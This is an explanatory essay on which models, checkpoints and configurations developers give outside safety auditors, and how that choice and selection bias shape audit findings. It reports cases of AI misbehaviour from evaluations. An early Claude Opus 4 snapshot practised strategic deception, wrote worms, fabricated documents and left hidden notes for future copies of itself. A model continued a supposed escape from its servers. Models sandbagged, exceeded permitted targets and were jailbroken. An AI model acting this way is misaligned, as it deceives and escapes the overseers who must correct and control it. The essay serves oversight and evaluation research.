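# Which AI models and versions outside safety auditors are given, and how the choice shapes their findings

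## What developers hand to outside auditors

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour, and they often let outside organisations test it too. These organisations are called external auditors, evaluators or assessors. They bring methods and specialist knowledge that the company may lack, and they have less reason to favour the product. But unless the developer has published the model for anyone to download, an auditor can examine only what the developer supplies. "The model" is an imprecise description of this, because a developer has many versions of a single product, and they do not all behave the same way.

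### From a training run to a product

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text to predict what comes next. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Each is a working model that the developer could run, test or lend to somebody.

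Checkpoints from the same training run can differ enough to change an auditor's findings. Anthropic reported that early versions of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, occasionally agreed to harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks, when given certain instructions, and that later training largely fixed this. An auditor given an early version would have found a serious fault, while one given the final version would probably have found little of it, and both findings would have been accurate for the version tested.

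The developer eventually chooses a release candidate, the checkpoint it intends to release unless a problem turns up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the document published with the model to report its tests and safeguards, describes the usual procedure. Staff test several snapshots during training, then judge the risk from the release candidate's capabilities and the trend leading up to it. The company's own testers can therefore see how capabilities changed during training, while an outsider given only one checkpoint cannot.

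A model's behaviour depends on its configuration as well as its weights. The configuration consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation), the tools the model can use, how much reasoning it may do, the filters that block some requests and answers, and the surrounding software. Anthropic found that Opus 5, with the same weights, handled harmful requests better on the consumer site claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt.

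Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with identical weights. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those blocks for vetted customers. An auditor who asks Fable 5.1 for help attacking a computer network and gets none learns something about the filters but little about the model's skill. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in the card's summary, but "no safeguards" in the section on test methods. The first description fits better, since Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models.

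To test the worst a model can do, auditors ask for a version without safeguards, which developers can provide in two ways. They can switch off the filters, which changes the configuration but not the weights, or they can supply a "helpful-only" model. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) defines this as a model that answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI makes such models with different post-training, so a helpful-only model is a separate checkpoint that is never released to the public. The choice of version affected the results of Anthropic's test of whether Opus 5 could run a covert political influence campaign. The fully trained model refused the tasks, so its ability remained unknown, while the helpful-only version attempted them and fell well short of running an operation by itself.

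Auditors also ask for the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, before the developer summarises it or hides it from users. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to GPT-5's chain of thought. This let them identify cases of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, that the answers alone might not have revealed.

### Four choices

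A developer who agrees to an outside test must first decide which model to offer. By default, OpenAI gives access to models that it intends to make public or that are ready for production. This seems to exclude models that only the company's own staff use, however capable they are.

Auditors may receive early checkpoints of a model or only the final one. OpenAI supplied early checkpoints for GPT-5, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, across the field, outsiders until recently often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release.

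Developers also choose whether auditors test a model with its safeguards, without them, or both ways. OpenAI let its cybersecurity and biosafety testers work both with and without the safety measures, and Anthropic has external evaluators test model iterations with harmlessness training, without it, or both. These arrangements are sensible because tests without safeguards show what somebody who defeats them could do with the model, while tests with safeguards show how hard they are to defeat.

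Last, the developer sets the date and length of the test. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that evaluators often get far less time. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, auditors can try basic prompting and existing tests but usually cannot build new tests or rerun those that failed.

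Developers can't easily give auditors both a long testing period and the final version of a model. Twenty business days is four weeks, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a model may change a good deal in the last four weeks before release. To give auditors the full period, a developer must either hand over a checkpoint that is not yet final or delay a finished model's release by a month. Short tests of the final version and long tests of a slightly different one are both defensible, but commercial pressure will influence which one a developer chooses.

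An invented developer, Ashdown, shows how much these choices leave out. Ashdown has trained one model for the public and kept ten checkpoints of it, numbered in the order of training. Checkpoint 10 runs in its only public product, a chat assistant with its own system prompt, a search tool and a filter for harmful requests. Ashdown also has two internal-only models, one that writes code for its engineers and one that helps its researchers train the next model. An auditor asks to assess the safety of Ashdown's AI. If only two settings matter, the system prompt (present or absent) and the filter (on or off), the ten checkpoints make forty testable versions of the public model alone. Ashdown offers a single checkpoint of its own choosing, so the auditor will not see the other nine or either of the internal-only models.

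### Who the auditors are

Governments run some of these organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported paper from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The AI Security Institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers, and its mandate has centred on national security since 2025.

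The nonprofits include METR, which measures how far AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Commercial firms include Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity, and Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Developers may give one release to several of these auditors. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has sections on cyber tests by Irregular and both government institutes, and on a sandbagging test by Apollo Research.

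OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, nonprofits as well as firms, though some decline. The company says that no payment depends on the result. A more persistent worry is that developers choose their own reviewers, which experts raised about Anthropic and OpenAI in the Reuters article *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026).

Auditors also do two different jobs. They test models by giving them tasks, trying to break their safeguards and recording what happens, and they audit companies using documents, procedures and interviews with staff as evidence. SecureBio did the second job when it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The outside review that OpenAI arranged for gpt-oss, a model with downloadable weights, was partly of this kind too. OpenAI had trained the model further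 to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked the reviewers to criticise its methods and results, and changed the procedure in response.

Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. One of its examples is whether the company's monitoring covers every place where a model runs, which an auditor can't learn by prompting the model. This is part of the case for embedded evaluators, auditors who work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. The choice of version limits what a model test can show, because the results apply only to the version tested and, at best, closely related ones. An audit of the company can cover all of its models, provided the auditor knows they exist.

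The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends in its 2025 report on third-party assessments that auditors who apply their own methods get a "representative model version". It notes that auditors who want to replicate the developer's results may need a version nearly identical to the one the developer tested, which is often difficult to arrange.

### Depth of access

Discussions of auditors' access have mostly been about how much of a model's internals they can inspect, rather than which model or version they are given. There are three standard terms for these levels of access.

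- With black-box access an auditor can send the model prompts and read its outputs, which is enough to test whether a cleverly worded request gets past the safeguards.
- With grey-box access the auditor gets a limited view of the internals or limited control over them, and can for example train the model further on data of the auditor's choosing, to see whether harmful abilities emerge.
- With white-box access the auditor can inspect and alter everything inside the model, and can look in its internal activity (the "activations") for signs that it is underperforming on purpose.

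Deeper access to a model gives auditors better evidence. Prompting can cover only a tiny part of what users might type, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. They also report that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

How deeply an auditor can inspect a model is still a separate question from which versions the auditor is given. Charnock and colleagues class checkpoints, a helpful-only model and the raw chain of thought as black-box access, because an auditor can use them without seeing the model's internals. Hurel and colleagues adopt the three access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed, AL1 to AL3, but put the raw chain of thought one level deeper. An auditor with the shallowest access might therefore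 see more versions than one with the deepest, such as all ten of Ashdown's checkpoints rather than one.

Suppose that Ashdown grants full white-box access to checkpoint 4. The auditor can read every weight and write a faultless report on that checkpoint. But the public uses checkpoint 10, which has gone through six more stages of training and runs behind a filter. The report therefore doesn't show whether the public product is safe, and the quality of the work makes this easy to overlook. Black-box access to all ten checkpoints would at least show which way the model was changing, though it would be a poor way to look for a backdoor.

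An auditor who can train the model further can turn the supplied checkpoint into a new version, including a rough substitute for a helpful-only model that the developer declined to supply. But the auditor can do this only with models it already has. Training checkpoint 4 further will not show what Ashdown's engineers did to it afterwards, or anything about the two internal-only models.

### Why developers limit what they hand over

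Most of developers' reasons for caution would apply even to an entirely honest company. The most obvious is that models and information can leak. A malicious employee of an auditor could use a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack, and a list of tricks that defeat a filter is nearly as useful to an attacker. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives usefulness to malicious actors as one reason the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work.

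Protecting commercial secrets is another concern. Researchers have shown that the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word, which a grey-box auditor can see, may be enough to work out details of its architecture. Auditors who serve several developers could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also bear on how risky the model is. METR's staff now have roughly the same access to Anthropic's systems as the company's own risk assessors, but even they may not see the model's architecture.

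The Frontier Model Forum holds that open-ended tests are most valuable on models that are in use or about to be, because the findings then reflect real capabilities and not "development artifacts". A published report on the early versions of Claude Opus 4, for example, would have described faults that Anthropic later largely removed. Each version supplied also takes staff time, because employees have to set up and secure access, answer the auditor's questions and watch for misuse, often while preparing a release.

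Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of the security and staffing problems with measures familiar from other industries: interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's own servers, accounts that expire, confidentiality agreements, and a single employee to deal with the auditor. They are probably right about the security of ordinary checkpoints, since they say black-box access offers strong security guarantees. Fear of leaks is a much better argument against white-box access or a helpful-only model than against letting the auditor query checkpoints 8 and 9 as well as 10. Ashdown would have to object that the extra checkpoints are unfinished, or that its engineers are busy. Both may be true, but they don't justify letting Ashdown choose which checkpoints the auditor gets.

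## When the tested version differs from the version in use

Auditors seldom examine the exact system that people later use. After saving the auditor's copy, the developer may train the model for a few more weeks, turn its filters back on, connect different tools, or change the product after the audit. Any of these changes can make a finding misleading, even if nobody chose the version to get a favorable result. A finding about the tested version applies to the target system (the model and configuration in actual use) only if the differences between the two do not affect the property tested. When this condition holds, the tested version is representative of the target system for that property.

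A tested version can represent the version in use on some properties but not others. Suppose Ashdown's training after checkpoint 4 taught its model to refuse harmful requests without changing its knowledge of chemistry. Auditors could then use checkpoint 4 to assess the chemical knowledge of the version in use, but not how often it refuses harmful requests.

If m(T) is the result on the tested version and m(S) is the result the same test would have given on the target system, the error from testing the wrong version is m(T) − m(S). It is positive when the test overstates the property and negative when it understates it. More runs on the tested version do not shrink this error, because they only make the estimate of m(T) more precise. Auditors rarely know how large the error is, because they would have to run the test on both versions to find out.

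Auditors can often tell whether a test set-up understates or overstates a model's dangerous abilities. If it understates an ability and the model shows that ability anyway, the finding also holds for the version in use. If the model doesn't show the ability, the test is only weak evidence that the version in use lacks it. When the set-up overstates an ability, a finding that the model lacks it carries over to the version in use, but a finding that the model has it may not.

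### An earlier checkpoint

Later training can remove a fault or add an ability, so testing an early checkpoint may make the product seem more or less dangerous than it is.

The first kind of error probably affected a well-known test from 2025. Anthropic contracted with Apollo Research to test an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. In most of the tests, Apollo gave the model a system prompt telling it to pursue some goal "at any cost", and in none did it use a typical prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. According to Apollo's summary, reproduced in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied, and sometimes kept up the deception under questioning. In some runs it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents, or left hidden notes for future copies of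 itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, but still advised against deploying it publicly or internally.

Anthropic had seen much the same in its own tests. It attributed the results "largely but not entirely" to the snapshot's tendency to obey harmful system prompts, which it had not yet corrected when Apollo ran its tests. Anthropic had no Apollo results for the final model. Based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits, it believed the final model behaved roughly in line with other models already in use.

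That belief is plausible, because Anthropic had found a cause and treated it, and other behaviour had changed too. When its staff tried to get early snapshots to state their goals, the answers ranged from silly to malicious and included ending human civilisation, while the final model typically named only harmless goals. But if the final model thought it had already begun escaping from Anthropic's servers, it would still generally carry on, because Anthropic had added training against this only very late. Even so, Apollo's result probably overstates how deceptive the released model was. Rerunning Apollo's tests on the final checkpoint would have shown by how much, but nobody measured this. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" not to engage Apollo a second time.

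*Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a glaring flaw can hide subtler ones, because the auditor may blame the known flaw for behaviour that has some other cause. If part of the snapshot's deception had nothing to do with obeying system prompts, the fix would have left that part in place, and Apollo's report could not have separated it from the rest. The post still describes early outside testing as valuable. Such testing is valuable mainly to the developer, who still has time to act on the results, but it is weaker evidence about the product than a test of the final model.

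Claude Mythos Preview is an example of the opposite error. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. It could not finish "Cooling Tower", a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment.

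UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic's partners also had the newer checkpoint. The institute's first results therefore came from a version that appears weaker than the one in use.

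The difference between versions confused the public argument about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some testers had used the early checkpoint, whose hacking ability was very close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sceptics cited the similar scores as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated. They were right about the early checkpoint, but Glasswing partners had a much stronger one.

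Ten runs per checkpoint are too few to show by themselves that the newer one is better. If the two were equally able and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as six and three about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates compatible with the result, runs from 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and from 26% to 88% for six. The "Cooling Tower" results add a little evidence of improvement. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts there and failed them all, chance would produce a gap as wide as three to none about one time in five. UK AISI's figure for GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones" also changed. It was two in ten in the first report, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, and three in ten in the later post.

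Combining many tests gives better evidence of a real difference. Epoch AI merged about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. On that index, the version given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The uncertainty is wide (three to thirteen months for the partners' version), but the result does not depend on a handful of runs. Counting completed steps also helps, because a run that stops at step 30 then counts for more than one that stops at step 5. UK AISI concluded that its estimates of the best systems' abilities can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. The ten runs alone would not justify this conclusion, but together with Epoch AI's index they make it likely.

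Testing an early checkpoint can also raise a result in some ways and lower it in others. In December 2024 the American and British AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They tested an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and made errors when calling tools and formatting its output. Staff tried it on a small set of tasks, read the transcripts, adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They then ran all the tests, made further corrections using the small set, and ran everything again.

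With this help, o1 solved 45% of the 40 hacking puzzles in a public set called Cybench, with ten attempts allowed at each puzzle. The best comparison model solved 35%. On the easiest of UK AISI's own hacking challenges, o1 scored lower, at 79% against 90%. Faulty tool use would lower such scores, while missing safeguards could raise them, because a model that refuses fewer tasks attempts more of them. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might do better, and they made no claims about other versions of o1. The Cybench gap was four puzzles, and by the institutes' own formula each score has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, not counting any uncertainty from how they set up the model. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) identifies the tested model only as "a version of the o1 model". Readers can't tell whether the released model would have scored above or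 below 45%.

### Safeguards on or off

Safeguards are meant to change what a user gets from a model, so switching them on or off is bound to affect some test results. Tests tend to understate what the model can do when safeguards are on, and they overstate what an ordinary user can obtain when safeguards are off.

A rule that auditors should simply test what the developer ships would exclude the helpful-only model, which is never released to the public. Yet this model is the better sample for testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, because a model can have that ability even if it refuses to use it. The helpful-only model is unsuitable for measuring how hard it is to get such help from the product, since it lacks the product's safeguards.

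Auditors who want to answer both questions therefore need both versions, as METR (2026) had for GPT-5.6 Sol, and must report the results separately. UK AISI kept its results for GPT-5.5 separate and evaluated the safeguards on their own. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that UK AISI stressed that its capability tests do not necessarily reflect what the public can access.

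A helpful-only model is imperfect even for testing capability. Anthropic's staff read transcripts from tests of whether Claude Opus 4 could help make dangerous weapons. One test required detailed instructions for synthesising influenza. In around 2% of the transcripts that recorded the helpful-only version's reasoning, that reasoning included a plan to hold back detail because it could cause harm. Some of the refusal training had survived, so the score may slightly understate the model's ability. The different training could also have made the model better or worse at the task. An auditor who has both versions can check for this by comparing their scores on harmless problems of similar difficulty.

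For other tests, the choice of version hardly matters. Anthropic found that most of the dangerous-capability tasks it sampled were so dry and technical that even models with ordinary refusal training attempted them. Auditors can run such tasks on the released model and don't need a version without refusal training, which would be dangerous if it leaked.

Tests of a model's conduct need more care than tests of its skill. OpenAI built one to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Sol's figure probably overstates how often the product misbehaved, since the product has those safeguards, but it is the right number for deciding how much misbehavior they must prevent. The comparison with Astra is fair only if Astra was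 also tested without production safeguards.

A finding about one model's safeguards may not apply to other models in the same release either. The GPT-5.6 release consists of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, and OpenAI adapted the safeguards to what each one can do. An auditor who fails to break Sol's protections has therefore learned little about Luna's.

### Tools and reasoning effort

An auditor also has to choose a harness and a reasoning effort. The harness is the software that passes tasks to the model, keeps its notes and runs its tools, and the reasoning effort controls how much the model thinks before it acts. Testing with a simpler set-up than the product's usually understates the model's ability, while testing with a more generous one overstates it.

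On the same day in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra received a best score of 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, offers the same minimal "Standard" harness to every company's models. With it, the model decides what to write in its notes and carries only those notes forward through the game. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort.

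| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort greatly affected results with the Standard harness, where the low setting did worse than no reasoning effort, but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter still beat its maximum-effort run in the Standard harness by 34 points. An auditor who had tested only one harness would have misjudged how much reasoning effort matters in the other. The 99.9% run was also the cheaper of the two best runs, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so its advantage did not come from a larger budget.

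Both scores are valid, but for different systems. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to find out how well a model does with its maker's own features. Customers who build on OpenAI's interface with those features switched on have a system much closer to the one tested with the Provider Adapter, so 62.7% seriously understates how well the model performs for them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this complaint in July about GPT-5.6 Sol. For the same reason, auditors should be wary of a bare harness when they test for dangerous abilities, where a company would prefer a low score, unlike on a puzzle benchmark.

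Scores from different harnesses are not comparable. Many press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

Auditors sometimes accept tests that they know understate a model's abilities so that they can compare results over time. UK AISI measures how long a hacking task models can reliably complete, using a simple harness and limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges that this understates what models can do. GPT-5.5 solved five of the institute's six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt once the institute removed it. A well-funded attacker might therefore achieve more than the limited tests indicate.

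Early results for OpenAI's o3, by contrast, overstated how well the released model would perform. In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles. OpenAI asked for two settings, 6 samples per puzzle and 1,024, and the second used about 172 times as much computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the preview scored 75.7% and 87.5% on 100 puzzles that were not public. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that the model OpenAI released four months later scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium.

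According to ARC Prize, the released o3 was a different model from the preview, accepted images as input, had less computing power available for each answer, and had received further training for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but did not train the released model directly on them. Because all of this changed together, nobody can attribute the drop of 23 points or more to a single cause. Anyone who judged the upcoming release by the preview would have expected too much of it.

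A score can also mislead when the tested model and setting are the ones on sale. At its high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles, and 82% of those were right. ARC Prize did not rank this score because the puzzles that came back first tended to be easier, so they did not represent the whole test. If it had counted the missing answers as wrong, the score would have been about 30%.

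Developers also judge whether safety results still apply when a model uses more computing. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra computing that works on a problem in parallel. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra computing could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed. OpenAI is right to decide this property by property. Relying on GPT-5.5's results is easier to accept for refusals than for hacking, where UK AISI found that more computing keeps improving results.

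### Updates after the audit

Even when auditors test the same version that the public uses, the two may not stay the same, because developers keep changing their products. Once a developer fixes a weakness that an auditor found, that finding is out of date. A finding that a model is safe can also become out of date if the developer adds a tool, loosens a filter or trains the model further.

UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single technique that defeated its safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem in the version it was trying to check. The published finding therefore describes safeguards that OpenAI has since changed,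 and it does not show whether the same jailbreak still works. Even a successful check would have covered only that jailbreak, and the experts would have had reason to look for another after finding the first in six hours.

Much of the change comes from the audits themselves. OpenAI describes "rapid feedback loops" with the British and American institutes, whose testers report vulnerabilities that the company then fixes. These fixes are a desirable result of safety testing, but they quickly make the audit's report out of date unless the auditors retest the parts that changed.

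Auditors do not always need to repeat the whole evaluation for a new version. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it started from its earlier conclusion about GPT-5, which also covered further incremental development of similar models. METR thought such models unlikely to create danger by automating AI research or by copying themselves and surviving outside human control. It found no differences critical to those risks in the new model's architecture, in what its training rewarded, or in the tools and permissions through which it could act. METR also took a new measurement, estimating that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take skilled people 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. It judged this in line with the existing trend.

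The new measurement matters because a developer may not realise that a change is important, or may leave it off the list it gives the auditor. An auditor of Ashdown could work in the same way and state in the report which changes would invalidate its conclusions. The finding would no longer apply if Ashdown later let its chat assistant run code on users' computers, even if checkpoint 10's weights had not changed, but it would still apply if Ashdown only moved the assistant to faster servers.

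## How choosing the sample changes the finding

An auditor can run every test honestly and still report a misleading result if the developer chose the version with its likely performance in mind. This is selection bias, a systematic error that arises when the choice of cases to examine is not independent of the result. Unlike an accidental mismatch between versions, it pushes the finding in a predictable direction, usually the one the developer prefers.

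### How Ashdown might choose

Ashdown could run the auditor's test on all ten checkpoints of its public model and hand over the one that failed least. This is easy if the auditor uses a published test or shares the test early so that Ashdown's engineers can set it up.

Ashdown could also choose a checkpoint likely to do well without running the auditor's test. Suppose its engineers know that checkpoint 9 came straight after a round of refusal training, and that checkpoint 6 tended to agree to anything. If they offer checkpoint 9 for this reason, they can roughly predict the test result from their private knowledge.

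Or Ashdown might send checkpoint 8 because it was the newest one ready when the auditor's access began. Over many audits, this won't bias the findings as long as a checkpoint's readiness is unrelated to its safety. But if Ashdown's staff only have time to package a checkpoint for outsiders after they finish a round of safety training, auditors will keep receiving unusually well-behaved checkpoints. This biases the findings as much as if Ashdown had picked those checkpoints deliberately.

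### Luck and real differences

Suppose that each checkpoint independently has a 20% chance of passing the audit. The chance that at least one of k checkpoints passes is then 1 − 0.8^k, which is 67% for five checkpoints and 89% for ten. If Ashdown tests all ten and gives the auditor one that passes, its chance of passing the audit rises from 20% to 89%. The real increase is probably smaller, because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. If all ten always passed or failed together, choosing among them would not raise the chance at all.

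The value of such a pass depends on why the pass rate is 20%. Two checkpoints in ten might pass every time, or all ten might be equally mediocre and each pass one attempt in five by luck. If a checkpoint that passed were tested again, it would pass in the first case but have only a 20% chance in the second.

Failure rates work the same way. Suppose all ten checkpoints have a true failure rate of 10% and Ashdown runs each of them 100 times. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the lowest of the ten will on average be about 5.7%. If the auditor allows at most five failures in 100 runs, each checkpoint has a 6% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 45%.

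This advantage disappears on a retest. In 100 new runs, the winning checkpoint will fail 10% of the time on average, like all the others. A larger initial test also shrinks the advantage. With 10,000 runs per checkpoint, the lowest failure rate would average about 9.5%.

A real difference between checkpoints persists when the test is repeated. Suppose checkpoint 7 has a true failure rate of 2% and the other nine have a rate of 10%. With 100 runs each, checkpoint 7 will have the lowest rate outright about 94% of the time, and it will average 2% again on a retest. Repeating the test will keep giving the auditor an accurate rate for checkpoint 7, but that rate understates the failure rate of checkpoint 10, which the public uses.

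A developer who chooses a checkpoint after seeing its test results can exploit both luck and real differences between checkpoints. Retesting the same checkpoint removes only the error from luck. A developer who chooses using private knowledge can exploit only real differences, so retesting does not reduce the error.

### When choosing the best is sound

If Ashdown finds that checkpoint 7 is truly the safest, gives it to the auditor and then releases it, the choice has not biased the finding, because the audit describes the system people use. The public also gets a safer product than checkpoint 10. Comparing several candidates before release is good practice, and auditors should want developers to do it.

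The score Ashdown used to choose checkpoint 7 will still be slightly too good, since some luck probably helped the winner. The auditor should therefore test checkpoint 7 again rather than use Ashdown's score. Ashdown also needs to have picked the checkpoint that is safest in use, which may not be the one that does best on a particular test. The conclusion applies only to checkpoint 7 and does not show that Ashdown's training reliably produces safe models, because the same training produced nine worse checkpoints.

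### The disclosure argument

Perhaps auditors need not worry about hidden checkpoints, because a developer that hides the bad ones will give itself away. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument of this kind in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods. Applied to an audit of Ashdown, it has five premises:

1. Ashdown wants the auditor to think as well of its models as possible.
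2. Ashdown can stay silent but cannot lie, because the auditor can check whatever it reveals.
3. Revealing a result costs Ashdown nothing.
4. The auditor knows what there is to reveal.
5. The auditor treats a missing result as bad news, and Ashdown knows this.

Suppose a model's failure rate is equally likely to be any whole percentage from 1 to 10, and each developer knows its own model's rate. If every developer stayed silent, the auditor would assume the average, 5.5%, so developers with rates of 5% or less would do better to reveal them. Once they have, a silent developer must have a rate between 6% and 10%, and the auditor assumes 8%. Developers at 6% and 7% now have a reason to reveal their rates too. The assumed rate for the rest rises to 9%, so developers at 8% reveal theirs, and then to 9.5%, so developers at 9% do the same. Only developers at 10% gain nothing by revealing their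 rate, and the auditor can infer it from their silence.

Economists call this process unravelling. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) apply it to data in *Strategic Sample Selection*, where a researcher who collects a large batch of results and cannot commit to holding some back ends up disclosing all of them.

The process breaks down when the auditor does not know which models exist. Suppose that half of all developers have an internal-only model, with the same ten possible failure rates, and the other half have none, which counts as a rate of zero because it adds no risk. A developer without such a model cannot prove that it has none, so the auditor cannot distinguish it from a developer that is hiding one. If everyone is silent, the auditor assumes an average rate of 2.75%. Developers at 1% and 2% then reveal their models, which raises the assumed rate for the rest to about 2.9%.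 Developers from 3% to 10% stay silent because revealing their models would show a higher rate than the auditor assumes. The auditor therefore assumes a rate of about 2.9% even for a developer whose actual rate is 10%.

Auditors can more easily notice missing results for checkpoints of a known model. If an auditor knows that Ashdown saved ten checkpoints but receives results for three, it can see that seven are missing. A model register, a complete list of a developer's models and significant checkpoints, would let auditors do the same for internal-only models.

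The argument has other weak premises. Developers have real security and staffing reasons for holding things back, so an auditor cannot treat every refusal as a hidden failure. Auditors also cannot always check what they receive. Charnock and colleagues describe the information that developers give evaluators as limited and often unverifiable. Finally, the argument requires the auditor's scepticism to have consequences for the developer. The auditor would have to write in its report that it assumes the worst about whatever it did not see, which is awkward when it depends on the same developer for its next invitation.

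### Learning from a selected sample

An auditor who knows how the developer chose the sample can adjust for that choice. Di Tillio and colleagues asked whether a selected sample is more or less informative than a random one of the same size. In their model, an evaluator tries to estimate an underlying quality, such as a student's ability, from several noisy measurements. These are either random or the highest few from a larger batch, as when a student may choose which exam questions to answer.

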